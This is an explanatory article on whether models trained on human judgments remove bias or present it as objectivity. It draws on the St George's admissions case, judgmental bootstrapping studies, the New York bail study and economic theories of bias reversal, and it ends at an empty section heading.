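# Do models trained on human judgments remove bias or present it as objectivity?

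## What it means to train a model on human judgments

Many computer models learn from records of human decisions. For example, examination boards keep the marks that teachers gave to essays, and AI companies pay people to say which of two answers they prefer. A statistical program can search these records for a rule that gives similar answers in new cases. Unlike people, the rule gives the same case the same answer every time, and the organisations that use it often call it neutral because of this consistency. Whether it is neutral depends on how far it reproduces the prejudices of the people who made the original decisions.

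An early and unusually well-documented case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an admissions assessor, began writing a program to do the first screening of applicants. Schwartz's *Untold History of AI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2019) reports that assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants at this stage, on the written form alone, while about 70% of those interviewed received an offer. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped to end inconsistencies in how his colleagues read the forms. He studied how they chose, wrote rules that reproduced their choices, and adjusted the rules until, by 1979, the program's results agreed with the panel's. By 1982 it did all the initial screening.

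In early 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It then lowered the chances of women and of people with non-European names, whatever their academic record. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, estimated that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview solely because of their sex or presumed race. Later accounts differ. Schwartz gives the number of applicants as 2,500, and Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, describes the 60 as non-Caucasian applicants in a single year.

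In November 1986, according to *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020), senior lecturer Joe Collier happened to walk past an office where an administrator was running the program. He asked the administrator to enter the same applicant twice, first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, which changed the result from an interview to a rejection because higher scores were worse. Schwartz reports a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three points for women, which add up to the 18-point difference Collier saw. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, took the matter to the commission.

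Lowry and Macpherson thought the program added no prejudice of its own. They described it as "merely reflecting that already in the system" and cited its "90-95% correlation" with the panel's gradings. This is plausible, but the figure cannot establish it. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not the share of applicants who received the same decision from both, though later accounts often treat it as that share. Even if it were, the program and the panel would have disagreed on 5 to 10% of applicants, or 100 to 200 people a year. Sixty wrongly rejected applicants would fit within that number, so the program could have been harsher than the panel on minority applicants, or milder, and still have passed Franglen's test.

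St George's compared well with most other London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, though *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine* (Gulliver, 2019) puts the Royal Free at 14%. Burke and Collier compiled these percentages from the names of students who sat their final examinations in 1982, 1983 and 1984. Those students had applied before the program took over the screening, so the 12% reflects the choices of human selectors. Clearing, the late round in which British universities fill leftover places after examination results are out, also helps explain the figure. Younge reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came in this way, against 11% of Caucasian entrants. Because many minority students got in on their grades through clearing, a headcount of the student body did not show how the school treated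 minority applicants in the main admissions round.

### Judges, labels and criteria

A *judge*, or rater, is a person whose decisions, scores or preferences serve as training data. A *label* is the value that a model learns to predict for each case; at St George's it was the panel's grading. The *criterion* is what one wants to know, such as who would make a good doctor. The label is a proxy for the criterion, and may be a poor one.

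Labels can be biased or noisy. *Bias* is systematic error in one direction. The kind that matters most here depends on a person's group or on some irrelevant feature, such as a surname. *Noise* is unsystematic scatter, where the same case gets different answers from different judges, or from one judge on different days. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *When noise influences decision making*, expect to find noise wherever people make judgments. Collins, in *Noise*, illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale, which is biased if it always reads four kilograms too heavy and noisy if it gives a different reading each time.

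In the following made-up example three judges mark the same four applicants out of 20. The column for true quality holds the criterion.

| Applicant | Name | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | European | 14 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| B | European | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| C | Non-European | 14 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| D | Non-European | 10 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

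The judges disagree about every applicant, but averaging their scores cancels this noise, so A and B come out at exactly their true quality. C and D come out three points too low because all three judges mark down non-European names. This is *shared bias*, a bias that most judges have in common. Averaging does not cancel it, and adding a hundred more judges with the same habit would not help. If only Judge 3 had a particular prejudice, averaging would dilute it to a third of its size, and a larger panel would dilute it further.

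A model trained on these scores and the applicants' names will learn to subtract three points for a non-European name, because that brings its predictions closest to the labels. The labels don't show that this is a mistake. Without the true-quality column, which no real admissions office has, the scores fit equally well with the judges being prejudiced or with C and D being weaker applicants than A and B.

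Shared bias extended beyond one London panel. McManus and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, found that such applicants fared significantly less well at 12 of 28 British medical schools. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to applicants' names. A program trained on decisions from all 28 schools would have had far more data than Franglen's but quite possibly would have applied a similar penalty.

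### Judgment labels and outcome labels

The panel's gradings are *judgment labels*, which record what a person decided, scored or preferred. Other models learn from *outcome labels*, which record what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, makes a similar distinction between types of automation. Software can execute rules that people have already written down, learn to replicate people's informal judgments, or find whatever predicts a chosen target. Franglen's program falls between the first two, since he wrote the rules by hand but derived them from his colleagues' past choices.

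Essay-grading models are trained on judgment labels: they learn to predict the mark a teacher or examiner would give. *Reward models* are also trained on human judgments. They learn from the choices that people, called annotators, make between AI answers, and developers then use the models' scores to train an AI system. Both kinds of model succeed, by the standard of their training, when they imitate people well.

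Credit scores mostly predict whether someone will repay a loan, and recidivism scores mostly predict whether someone will be arrested or convicted again. People still affect which of these outcomes get into the data, and sometimes what the outcomes look like, even though they don't supply a score for the model to copy. A lender learns whether someone repays only if an earlier decision gave that person a loan. An arrest record shows what the police saw and chose to act on. Barocas and colleagues point out that many crimes never lead to an arrest, and that officers may be quite selective in making arrests for the crimes they do observe.

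An outcome label can also miss the criterion even when no prejudiced person assigned it. Barocas and colleagues cite a hospital algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and others examined in 2019. Its developers wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, but trained it to predict the cost of each patient's treatment. Because of disparities in who seeks and receives care, treating Black patients cost less than treating equally sick patients of other races, and the algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit.

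Calling all four kinds of model "trained on expert judgments" therefore obscures where to look for bias in each. For an essay grader, the question is whether the examiners were biased. For a credit score, the first question is who is missing from the data, and for a recidivism score, it is who recorded the data. The shared label also makes it easy to mistake evidence about one kind of model for evidence about another. In the Blog of the APA's *The use of algorithms in society* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a bail algorithm as less biased than judges and "not at all noisy". The underlying research suggests that the strictest judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people, had they reserved jail for the riskiest defendants. But the algorithm predicts how defendants behave after release rather than imitating judges, so its success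 doesn't directly support a program that does imitate them.

### Three meanings of "objective"

People who call a model objective may mean that it is consistent, accurate, or impartial between groups. A consistent model gives the same answer to the same case. An accurate model gives answers close to the criterion. An impartial model, roughly, gives equal scores to people of equal quality, whatever their group.

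The four applicants show that a model can be more consistent and somewhat more accurate than the judges it learned from without being more impartial. A model that reproduced the averages in the last column would be perfectly consistent. It would miss an applicant's true quality by 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 for a single judge in the table. But applicant C would still score three points below the equally good applicant A, without the scatter in individual judges' scores that made the gap harder to see.

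Consistency is the easiest of the three to deliver and demonstrate, which may be why people so often accept it in place of the other two. Barocas and colleagues draw on a related distinction by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between two senses of "arbitrary". A decision can be arbitrary because the decision-maker applies no consistent rule, or because the rule has no good reason behind it. A coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes every season is applying a consistent rule, but the choice is still arbitrary in the second sense because shoe colour is not a good reason to pick a runner.

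Accuracy is also ambiguous, because it can mean agreement with the label or with the criterion. Franglen's program agreed with the label, which was the panel's decision, but that didn't show whether the panel could pick good doctors.

### The two rival claims

The claim that a model removes bias starts from the unfairness of noise, the inconsistency in how people judge similar cases. If two applicants are alike in every relevant respect and only one gets an interview because a more generous assessor read the application, the other is treated unfairly, even if nobody was prejudiced. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms eliminate noise, and so prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. They can also counteract cognitive biases because they rely on statistical predictors where people use mental shortcuts. Under some conditions, a model trained only on a judge's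 own decisions even comes closer to the correct answer than the judge does.

The second half of the argument, which Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Sunstein made in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), concerns bias that survives. As Ito summarises their reasoning, discrimination by people is hard to prove because they can invent justifications after the fact or act on a bias they do not know they have. A program is easier to test experimentally. Collier changed two entries on a screen and read off the penalty, but nobody could have run that test on the admissions panel, whose members would have remembered the form. Schwartz notes that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's got caught because its version was in code. Once someone has found such a penalty, a programmer can delete it, which nobody can do with a colleague's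 prejudice. Sunstein grants that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination through their inputs or through what they predict, and he limits his claim to properly constructed ones.

The opposing view is that the model hides bias because of the same features that make it appealing. Barocas and colleagues warn that learning from past decisions can lend a "veneer of objective assessment" to what remains subjective judgment, so that people see less reason to investigate it. Later writers call this bias laundering. The claim is as much about institutions as about statistics, and St George's provides considerable evidence for it. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed the program before its adoption and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, the junior administrator whom Collier later found at the screen, raised the discrimination internally, and his manager told him to keep it confidential.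 When Collier asked how the school selected its students, the dean replied that he would not understand the program. Schwartz reports that Franglen assured an internal review that the rules would have only marginal effects and came from past admissions data, thus using the program's basis in human decisions to defend it.

On this view, consistency makes matters worse. Among a dozen human assessors, an applicant with a foreign name might have been assessed by one who did not care about names, but after 1982 every such applicant faced the same rule. A model can also match its judges' decisions without sharing their reasons, and so reproduce their prejudices without their good sense. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an essay grader that rewards sophisticated vocabulary, which tends to accompany good writing, but cannot assess whether the argument is coherent.

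The disagreement is partly about what training does to bias, which mathematics and experiment can address, and partly about how people behave. The first claim requires someone with both access to the program and a motive to run Collier's experiment. The second predicts that the program's reputation will discourage such people from trying.

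## Noise: why a model of a judge can outperform the judge

A model trained only on a judge's decisions can be more accurate than the judge, even though it has no independent knowledge of the right answers. People get tired or distracted and apply their own rules inconsistently, which makes their answers noisy. A model keeps the rule and leaves out most of the noise. Psychologists worked out this argument decades before AI companies began training models on human preferences, and it is still the best reason to expect a model to improve on the people it imitates.

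### Models of clinicians and admissions committees

The research grew out of a dispute over clinical judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as how well a student would do, and found that the formulas did better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed 25 years of further studies and found none in which experts did better than a formula that used the same coded information. But researchers had fitted most of these formulas to known outcomes, which is impossible when nobody has recorded them.

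Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula fitted to the expert's own judgments would help too. He reanalysed data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on their scores on a personality test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Clinicians had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so the ratings could be checked against the diagnoses. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weights on the test's 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. Those weights, calculated without using the diagnoses, were the model of the judge.

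The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the typical model's had a correlation of .31. The gain was small, but 86% of the models did better than the psychologist they were based on. Even when Goldberg built the models on only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they did better in 72% of the comparisons.

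He also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The average reached .35, better than the typical model, and a model fitted to the average did slightly worse (.33). This makes sense if averaging and modelling remove much the same noise. Averaging takes far more work, though, because all 29 people have to rate every new patient.

Dawes tried the method on admissions to the psychology PhD program at the University of Oregon. He called it bootstrapping because the judges seemed to lift themselves by their own bootstraps. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that Dawes fitted the model to the committee's decisions on 384 applicants, and that the committee had admitted nobody whom the model placed in the bottom 55%. The faculty later rated the students who had enrolled, and those ratings correlated .19 with the committee's original ratings and .25 with the model's.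 Dawes could use only 23 students to assess the committee, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

The Oregon result carries more weight as one of several. Dawes set out five studies side by side, with correlations between each kind of prediction and the criterion:

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
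| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses (artificial task) | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges in every row, by between .03 and .17. The last two columns are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, which is that the model distils the judge's expertise. Dawes and Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas for each task with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that every variable counted in the plausible direction. On the whole these did about as well as the models of the judges, and giving every variable the same weight did better still. So the judges' particular weights added very little beyond knowing which variables to use and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

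That result shows only that a linear formula loses little accuracy when its weights are somewhat too large or too small. The formula can lose much more accuracy when a variable counts in the wrong direction, and it can be unfair when it includes a variable that should not count at all. The 15-point penalty for a non-European name at St George's was this last kind of mistake.

Later reviews broadly support the method. In the 11 comparisons Armstrong collected, models were more accurate than judges in eight, tied in two and less accurate in one. Kaufmann and Wittmann also found that models did better than judges in their meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), and the advantage was clearer when the criterion was objective than when it was a test score or someone's opinion. The size of the typical gain is less certain. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann warn in *A Critical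 Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for differences in study design.

### The lens model equation

The *lens model equation* shows where the gain comes from. It applies when a judge assesses many cases from the same set of cues, such as test scores, and when the true answers are available for comparison:

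r = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

- **r** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's answers and the criterion.
- **Re** measures how well the best linear formula can predict the criterion from the cues. The e stands for environment.
- **Rs** measures how well a linear formula can predict the judge's own answers from the cues. The s stands for subject. It is low when the judge is inconsistent, but also when the judge follows a rule that is not linear.
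- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas, so it measures how closely the judge's rule resembles the right one.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something real that a linear rule misses.

If the linear model of the judge replaces the judge, Rs becomes 1, because the model is itself a linear formula and so a linear formula predicts its answers perfectly. The factor √(1 − Rs²) is then zero, so the second term disappears, leaving G · Re.

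If we ignore the second term, a judge with G = 0.9, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.7 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378, while the model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The second term would make the judge more accurate than the model only if C were above about 0.28.

*"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) omits the second term because it is usually small, but it was not negligible in Goldberg's data. His typical psychologist had G = .68, Re = .46, Rs = .77 and C = .08. The first term comes to .24 and the second to nearly .05, which together give the observed .28, apart from rounding. The model gained about .07 by being consistent but lost more than half of that by ignoring whatever the psychologists knew beyond a linear rule, which left a small net gain.

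### What remains when the noise is gone

Suppose judges underrate the members of one group by 5 points on average, and their scores scatter at random with a standard deviation of 10. The mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the average squared difference between the scores and the truth. It equals the square of the bias plus the square of the scatter, here 25 + 100 = 125. A model that reproduced the judges' average score for each case, without the scatter, would reduce the error to 25.

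By this measure the model has removed 80% of the error, but it still scores members of the group 5 points too low. The error for everyone else has fallen from 100 to zero, so all the remaining error falls on the group.

The problem is even harder to see in correlations. Doherty and colleagues point out that the lens model equation leaves out bias, because a correlation does not reflect differences in averages. Marking everyone down by 5 points leaves a judge's r unchanged. Penalizing one group does lower r, but not by much. Suppose that true quality in the example has a standard deviation of 10 and that half the candidates belong to the underrated group. The judges' scores would then have a correlation of about .70 with true quality. Removing only the scatter would raise it to .97, while removing only the prejudice would raise it to .71, so anyone who chose between these reforms by correlation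 would leave the prejudice in place.

When the cues reveal who belongs to the group, the penalty is part of the judge's rule and lowers G in the equation. Modelling the judge raises Rs to 1 but leaves G unchanged.

Models of judges have nevertheless helped to correct a bias, in a case where the judges could not see gender. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which Roose and Doherty investigated a complaint about women's pay at Bowling Green State University in the 1970s. They gave 42 faculty volunteers 175 profiles of academics' education and performance, with no mention of gender, and asked what each person should earn. They then fitted a model to each volunteer's answers, applied the models to 349 real faculty members, and compared the average result with what the university paid. The comparison indicated a modest bias by sex, and the university adjusted some salaries. Hiding gender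 kept the volunteers from acting on it directly, and the models extended the volunteers' judgments to colleagues they had never assessed.

### The New York bail study

Goldberg's psychologists worked from test scores alone, but a judge also sees the defendant, so a model trained on the written record might lose useful knowledge along with the noise. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, working paper 2017, journal version 2018) tested this with data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Sunstein praised the bail algorithm from this research as less biased than judges.

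Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law allows the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court, so "crime" in the New York results mostly means failure to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues trained one model on outcome labels, which recorded whether released defendants came back, and another on judgment labels, which recorded whether the judge had released the defendant. Both models used recorded facts such as the current charge and prior arrests.

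Comparing models with judges is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if free. The researchers got around this by using differences in strictness between judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers began with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, since their behaviour after release was on record. They used each model to choose which of these people to jail as well, until the detention rate matched that of a stricter group of judges, and then counted how much crime this would have prevented.

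| Group of judges | Extra detention compared with the most lenient fifth | Crime cut by the judges | Crime cut by the model of the judges | Crime cut by the outcome-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Middle fifth | 9.6 points | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Second strictest fifth | 13.5 points | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

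The model of the judges did better than the judges in every row, although its training data contained nothing about who had returned to court. It achieved about a third of the outcome-trained model's extra crime reduction for the second most lenient group, and about half for the strictest group. Imitation compares slightly better when crime is held constant and detention is measured instead. To cut crime by 9.9%, the judges jailed an additional 6.6% of defendants. The model of the judges would have needed to jail an additional 4.7%, and the outcome-trained model 2.8%, so imitation would have avoided half as many of the judges' additional detentions as the outcome-trained model.

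Part of this gain could have come from pooling many judges, as it did when Goldberg averaged his psychologists. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained separate models on the decisions of single judges with very large caseloads. They report results for seven, and all seven models outperformed the actual decisions of the stricter groups of judges. This compares each model with groups of judges rather than with the one judge it copied, but it does show that a model trained on a single judge's decisions can do well. They also found that a model of the judges beat the judges in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 urban counties.

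The outcome-trained model predicted much better than the judges, but letting it decide every case in a simulation barely changed the racial make-up of the jail. About 82% of the New York defendants were Black or Hispanic, as were 88.9% of the people whom judges jailed. With the same number of people in jail, the simulated decisions reduced crime by 24.7%, and the Black or Hispanic share of those jailed was 90.1%. The Black share rose from 57.3% to 59.8%, and the Hispanic share fell slightly. The model did not use race as an input.

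When Kleinberg and colleagues then capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants the model could jail at the judges' level, crime still fell by 24.6%. When they required equal release rates for all groups, the minority share fell to 82% and crime still fell by 23%. The disparity narrowed because someone decided it should and wrote a rule to that effect, not because the model was consistent or accurate. The rule gave up fairly little of the reduction in crime.

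### Inconsistency and private knowledge

The case for imitation assumes that judges are mostly making mistakes when they depart from their usual rule. The model of the judges did better than the judges, which supports this assumption. If the judges had departed from the rule because they knew something that was not in the record, as economists often assume people do, the model should have done worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever moved the judges, perhaps their mood or a defendant's appearance, was mostly noise. The judges were least consistent about the highest-risk defendants and treated some of them as if they were low-risk.

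This seems right on average, but some departures may have been justified by facts that the record omits. Meehl called such facts "broken leg cues". Armstrong gives the example of a betting formula that will do badly if it has no variable for a race horse's broken leg, which may be obvious to a person looking at the horses. He accepts the point in principle but notes that no researcher had found it to be a serious problem in practice.

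Judges may also care about things other than whether a defendant returns to court, such as a job or a family that jail would put at risk. The New York data did not record these. Kleinberg and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges moved towards the guidelines, which suggests that their earlier decisions did not reflect the trade-offs they wanted. But they may have deferred to official advice, so this is weak evidence about what they valued.

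Consistency can also do harm when the rule is wrong. Models did worse than the judges in only one study in Armstrong's review, which covered 26,197 conscripts to the Israeli army. Interviewers had rated each man's chances of success, and the researchers checked the ratings against later disciplinary offences such as desertion. The interviewers' ratings correlated with the outcome at .230, and the models' at .216. The interviewers gave credit for independence, though there is little reason to expect it to keep a soldier out of trouble, and the models gave that credit every time. Armstrong makes a similar point about academic journals, whose reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings. An author with such a finding is better off with unreliable reviewers, since consistent ones would reject the paper every time.

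### Errors that judges share

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish *occasion noise*, the variation within a single judge from one occasion to the next, from *stable pattern noise*, the lasting differences in how judges weigh the facts of a case. A model of one judge removes occasion noise but keeps that judge's pattern, while a model trained on many judges also averages their patterns.

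Doherty and colleagues object to calling these lasting differences noise. They see the differences as judgment policies, which reflect people's goals and experience and are often grounds for honest disagreement. The objection is reasonable wherever there is no agreed criterion. If one examiner prizes originality and another prizes clear structure, the average of their marks reflects a standard that neither of them holds, and it is not obviously more correct than either mark.

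When there is a right answer, the value of averaging depends on how correlated the judges' errors are. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the average of n judges has an error variance of σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ². If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and are independent, averaging 29 judges reduces the variance from 100 to about 3.4. If the correlation is .3, the variance falls only to about 32, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 30.

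Goldberg's figures suggest that the psychologists' errors were far from independent. G, the match between their rule and the best one, rose only from .68 for a typical psychologist to .72 for the average of all 29. If each had misjudged the importance of the test scores differently, the average should have come close to the right weights. Averaging made the judgments more consistent but did little to correct the weights.

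Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn in the spring to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely, but the model's predictions had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The model was still of some use, because its weights showed that the experts were paying too much attention to the length of the ear.

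## Bias: when a model inherits it, reverses it or enlarges it

A model that leaves out its judges' noise may reproduce their bias, reverse it by favouring the group they treated worse, or enlarge it by turning a slight prejudice into a rule that it applies every time. The result depends mainly on which label the model learns to predict, how inconsistent the judges were, and whether the model has to give a yes-or-no answer.

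### What the model learns to predict

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model learning from prejudiced people inherits their bias with some labels but not with others. Its main example is a police force that searches pedestrians for contraband.

In their theory, an officer gains one unit by finding contraband and loses *c* for each search, so an unbiased officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband is at least *c*. Officers who are biased against African Americans gain an extra τ from searching them, which lowers the threshold for that group to *c* − τ. Economists call this *taste-based discrimination*. The officers judge each person's risk correctly but treat one group more harshly at the same level of risk. Officers also notice things that nobody records, such as a person's behavior.

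Suppose officers are biased against group B but not group A. In each group, half the people have a 40% chance of carrying contraband and the other half a 10% chance, so the true rate is 25% in both. Officers can tell the two halves apart, but the records do not show the difference. If *c* is 30% and τ is 20 points, the officers search only the riskier half of group A but everyone in group B. A developer could then train a model on any of three labels:

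| What the model predicts | Training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | People searched | 40% | 25% |
| Whether officers search the person | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Whether officers find contraband, counting the unsearched as innocent | Everyone | 20% | 25% |

Unbiased officers would have searched only the riskier half of group B too, and B's figures would have matched A's in every row. The actual officers' bias therefore lowered B's score from 40% to 25% in the first row and raised it in the other two.

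The first model would send the police towards group A, the group they had treated more leniently. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. The model overestimates A's risk by 15 points because its data include only the members of A who made an officer suspicious. Its estimate for B is accurate because the officers searched everyone in that group. Rambachan and Roth prove more generally that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the predicted risk of the over-searched group falls or stays the same as τ grows, while the other group's does not change.

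They also prove that the second model inherits the bias, since the officers' prejudice is part of what it learns to predict. Franglen's program at St George's was this kind of model. The third model also becomes harsher on group B as the officers become more biased, although it looks more objective because contraband is a physical fact. This happens because it treats every unsearched member of group A as innocent, when one in ten of them was carrying something.

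These results do not make the first model fair. Rambachan and Roth claim only that if its predictions are unfair to African Americans, predictions based on searches by unprejudiced officers would be even more unfair, because they would assign African Americans a higher risk than the first model does and white people the same risk.

The same reversal can occur when prejudice leaves a group with fewer records instead of more. A manager who is biased against Black applicants will hire only those who seem exceptionally good. Those hires do well in the job, so a model trained on employees' performance overestimates other Black applicants with similar CVs. Lenders' repayment records have a similar gap because they cover only people who were given loans.

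A firm may not want a model that overrates applicants in this way. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compared two models for screening applicants from a disadvantaged group, both trained on data from a prejudiced recruiter. One is trained to predict how well accepted applicants turned out, and the other to predict whom the recruiter would accept. Jin proved that the model predicting outcomes is more profitable when the recruiter's prejudice is below a certain level, and that the model predicting the recruiter's decisions is more profitable above it. A likely reason is that a very prejudiced recruiter accepts only outstanding members of the group. A model trained on the outcomes of these few people greatly overrates the rest, so the firm hires too many unqualified applicants.

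### When the reversal fails

Bias reversal depends on four assumptions. The first is selective labels, meaning that the data include search results only for the people officers chose to search, and the developer trains the model on those people alone. If the police had searched a random sample of each group, the model would have learned the true rate of 25% for both.

For the bias to affect these predictions in either direction, officers must also act on information that the records leave out. If the records showed which half of the group each person belonged to, the model would predict 40% for a high-risk person in either group, however many low-risk members of group B the officers had also searched.

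The prejudice also has to take a particular form, where officers rank people correctly within each group but use a lower threshold for searching one of the groups. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that results may differ if the discrimination comes from stereotypes or from officers being worse at judging one group. For example, if a false stereotype led officers to search only the lower-risk half of group B, the group's risk would appear to be 10% in their data. If more prejudiced officers searched everyone in the group, it would appear to be 25%.

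The last assumption, that officers record contraband accurately, is perhaps the hardest to accept. Rambachan and Roth mention that officers might fabricate evidence against African Americans or ignore evidence against white people. If officers in the example overlooked half the contraband they found on group A, A's recorded rate would fall from 40% to 20%. Group B's would still be 25%, so even the first model would be harsher on B.

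The effect of deleting race from the data depends on how well the other recorded facts, such as the place and time of the stop, predict it. If they predict it fully, the model can reconstruct it and the same reversal occurs. If they predict it only partly, the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

Rambachan and Roth tested the three labels on records from New York City's stop-and-frisk program, under which police made over four million stops and more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They used only stops that led to a search, so that they knew what each search had found, and they hid the officers' stated reasons for the stops from the model. Then they deleted some searches so that African Americans made up between 80% and 95% of the people searched, to imitate police forces with different degrees of bias. As the bias increased, the model trained on contraband placed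 fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while the other two placed more.

The simulated officers, however, were designed to follow the theory. They ranked people by predicted risk and used a lower threshold for one group. The exercise therefore shows that the mathematics works with realistic data. It doesn't show that New York's police were biased in this way, or that they recorded contraband fairly.

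### Inconsistency as an accidental experiment

Random errors in the officers' estimates of risk don't overturn Rambachan and Roth's results. Such errors matter much more in the theory that the economist Bo Cowgill presents in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), because they allow a model to become less biased than the people it learned from. Cowgill imagines a recruiter who can interview only one of two candidates. One candidate is more likely to pass, but the recruiter prefers the other's background. A consistent recruiter would choose the preferred candidate every time, and nobody would find out how the better one performs. A real recruiter is sometimes swayed by an unusual mood, the weather or a sports result and interviews the better candidate, which works like a small experiment by showing how that candidate performs.

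The developer's data record a 1 for every candidate who received an offer and a 0 for everyone else, including those who never had an interview. Suppose the better candidate passes 60% of interviews and the other passes 20%. Per 100 choices, the data would look like this:

| How often the recruiter picks the better candidate | Offers to the better candidate | Offers to the other | Which candidate the model always picks | Recruiter's success rate | Model's success rate |
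|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | The other | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 6 | 18 | The other | 24% | 20% |
| 20% | 12 | 16 | The other | 28% | 20% |
| 30% | 18 | 14 | The better | 32% | 60% |
| 40% | 24 | 12 | The better | 36% | 60% |

Below a threshold, here 25%, the model does worse than any recruiter who sometimes lapses, because it reproduces the recruiter's preference without the lapses that gave the better candidate a chance. Above the threshold, the model does better than the recruiter, because the better candidate's record is good enough to outweigh the small number of interviews.

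The threshold depends on how much worse the bias makes the recruiter's choices. If the preferred candidate passed 50% of interviews instead of 20%, the recruiter would have to pick the better one more than 45% of the time before the model detected the difference. Prejudices that lead to obviously bad choices are therefore the easiest for a model to correct, and those that do the employer little harm are likely to remain.

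Some bias remains in the data even when the model makes the right choice. In the 30% row, the better candidate looks about 1.3 times as likely to earn an offer but is actually three times as likely. Cowgill proves that this distortion disappears only if recruiters choose completely at random. He also finds that if interviewers unfairly mark down one type of candidate severely enough, no amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview will help.

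The developer in Cowgill's paper counts everyone the judges passed over as a failure, and in Rambachan and Roth's theory a model trained on that label inherits the judges' bias. Rambachan and Roth show that such a model treats a group worse than it would have if the judges had been less biased. This is compatible with Cowgill's result that the model may still treat the group better than the judges did. Someone deciding whether to replace a recruiter with a model needs Cowgill's comparison of the model with the judges.

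Cowgill's theory also implies that a model's close agreement with past decisions can be a bad sign. A model fits the data best when recruiters are consistent, which is when it copies their bias, and less well when their decisions vary enough to reveal their mistakes. The earlier *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) concludes that experts' decisions may be poor training data, because if experts are more consistent than novices, they make fewer of the chance departures from their usual decisions that a model could learn from.

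### A hiring experiment

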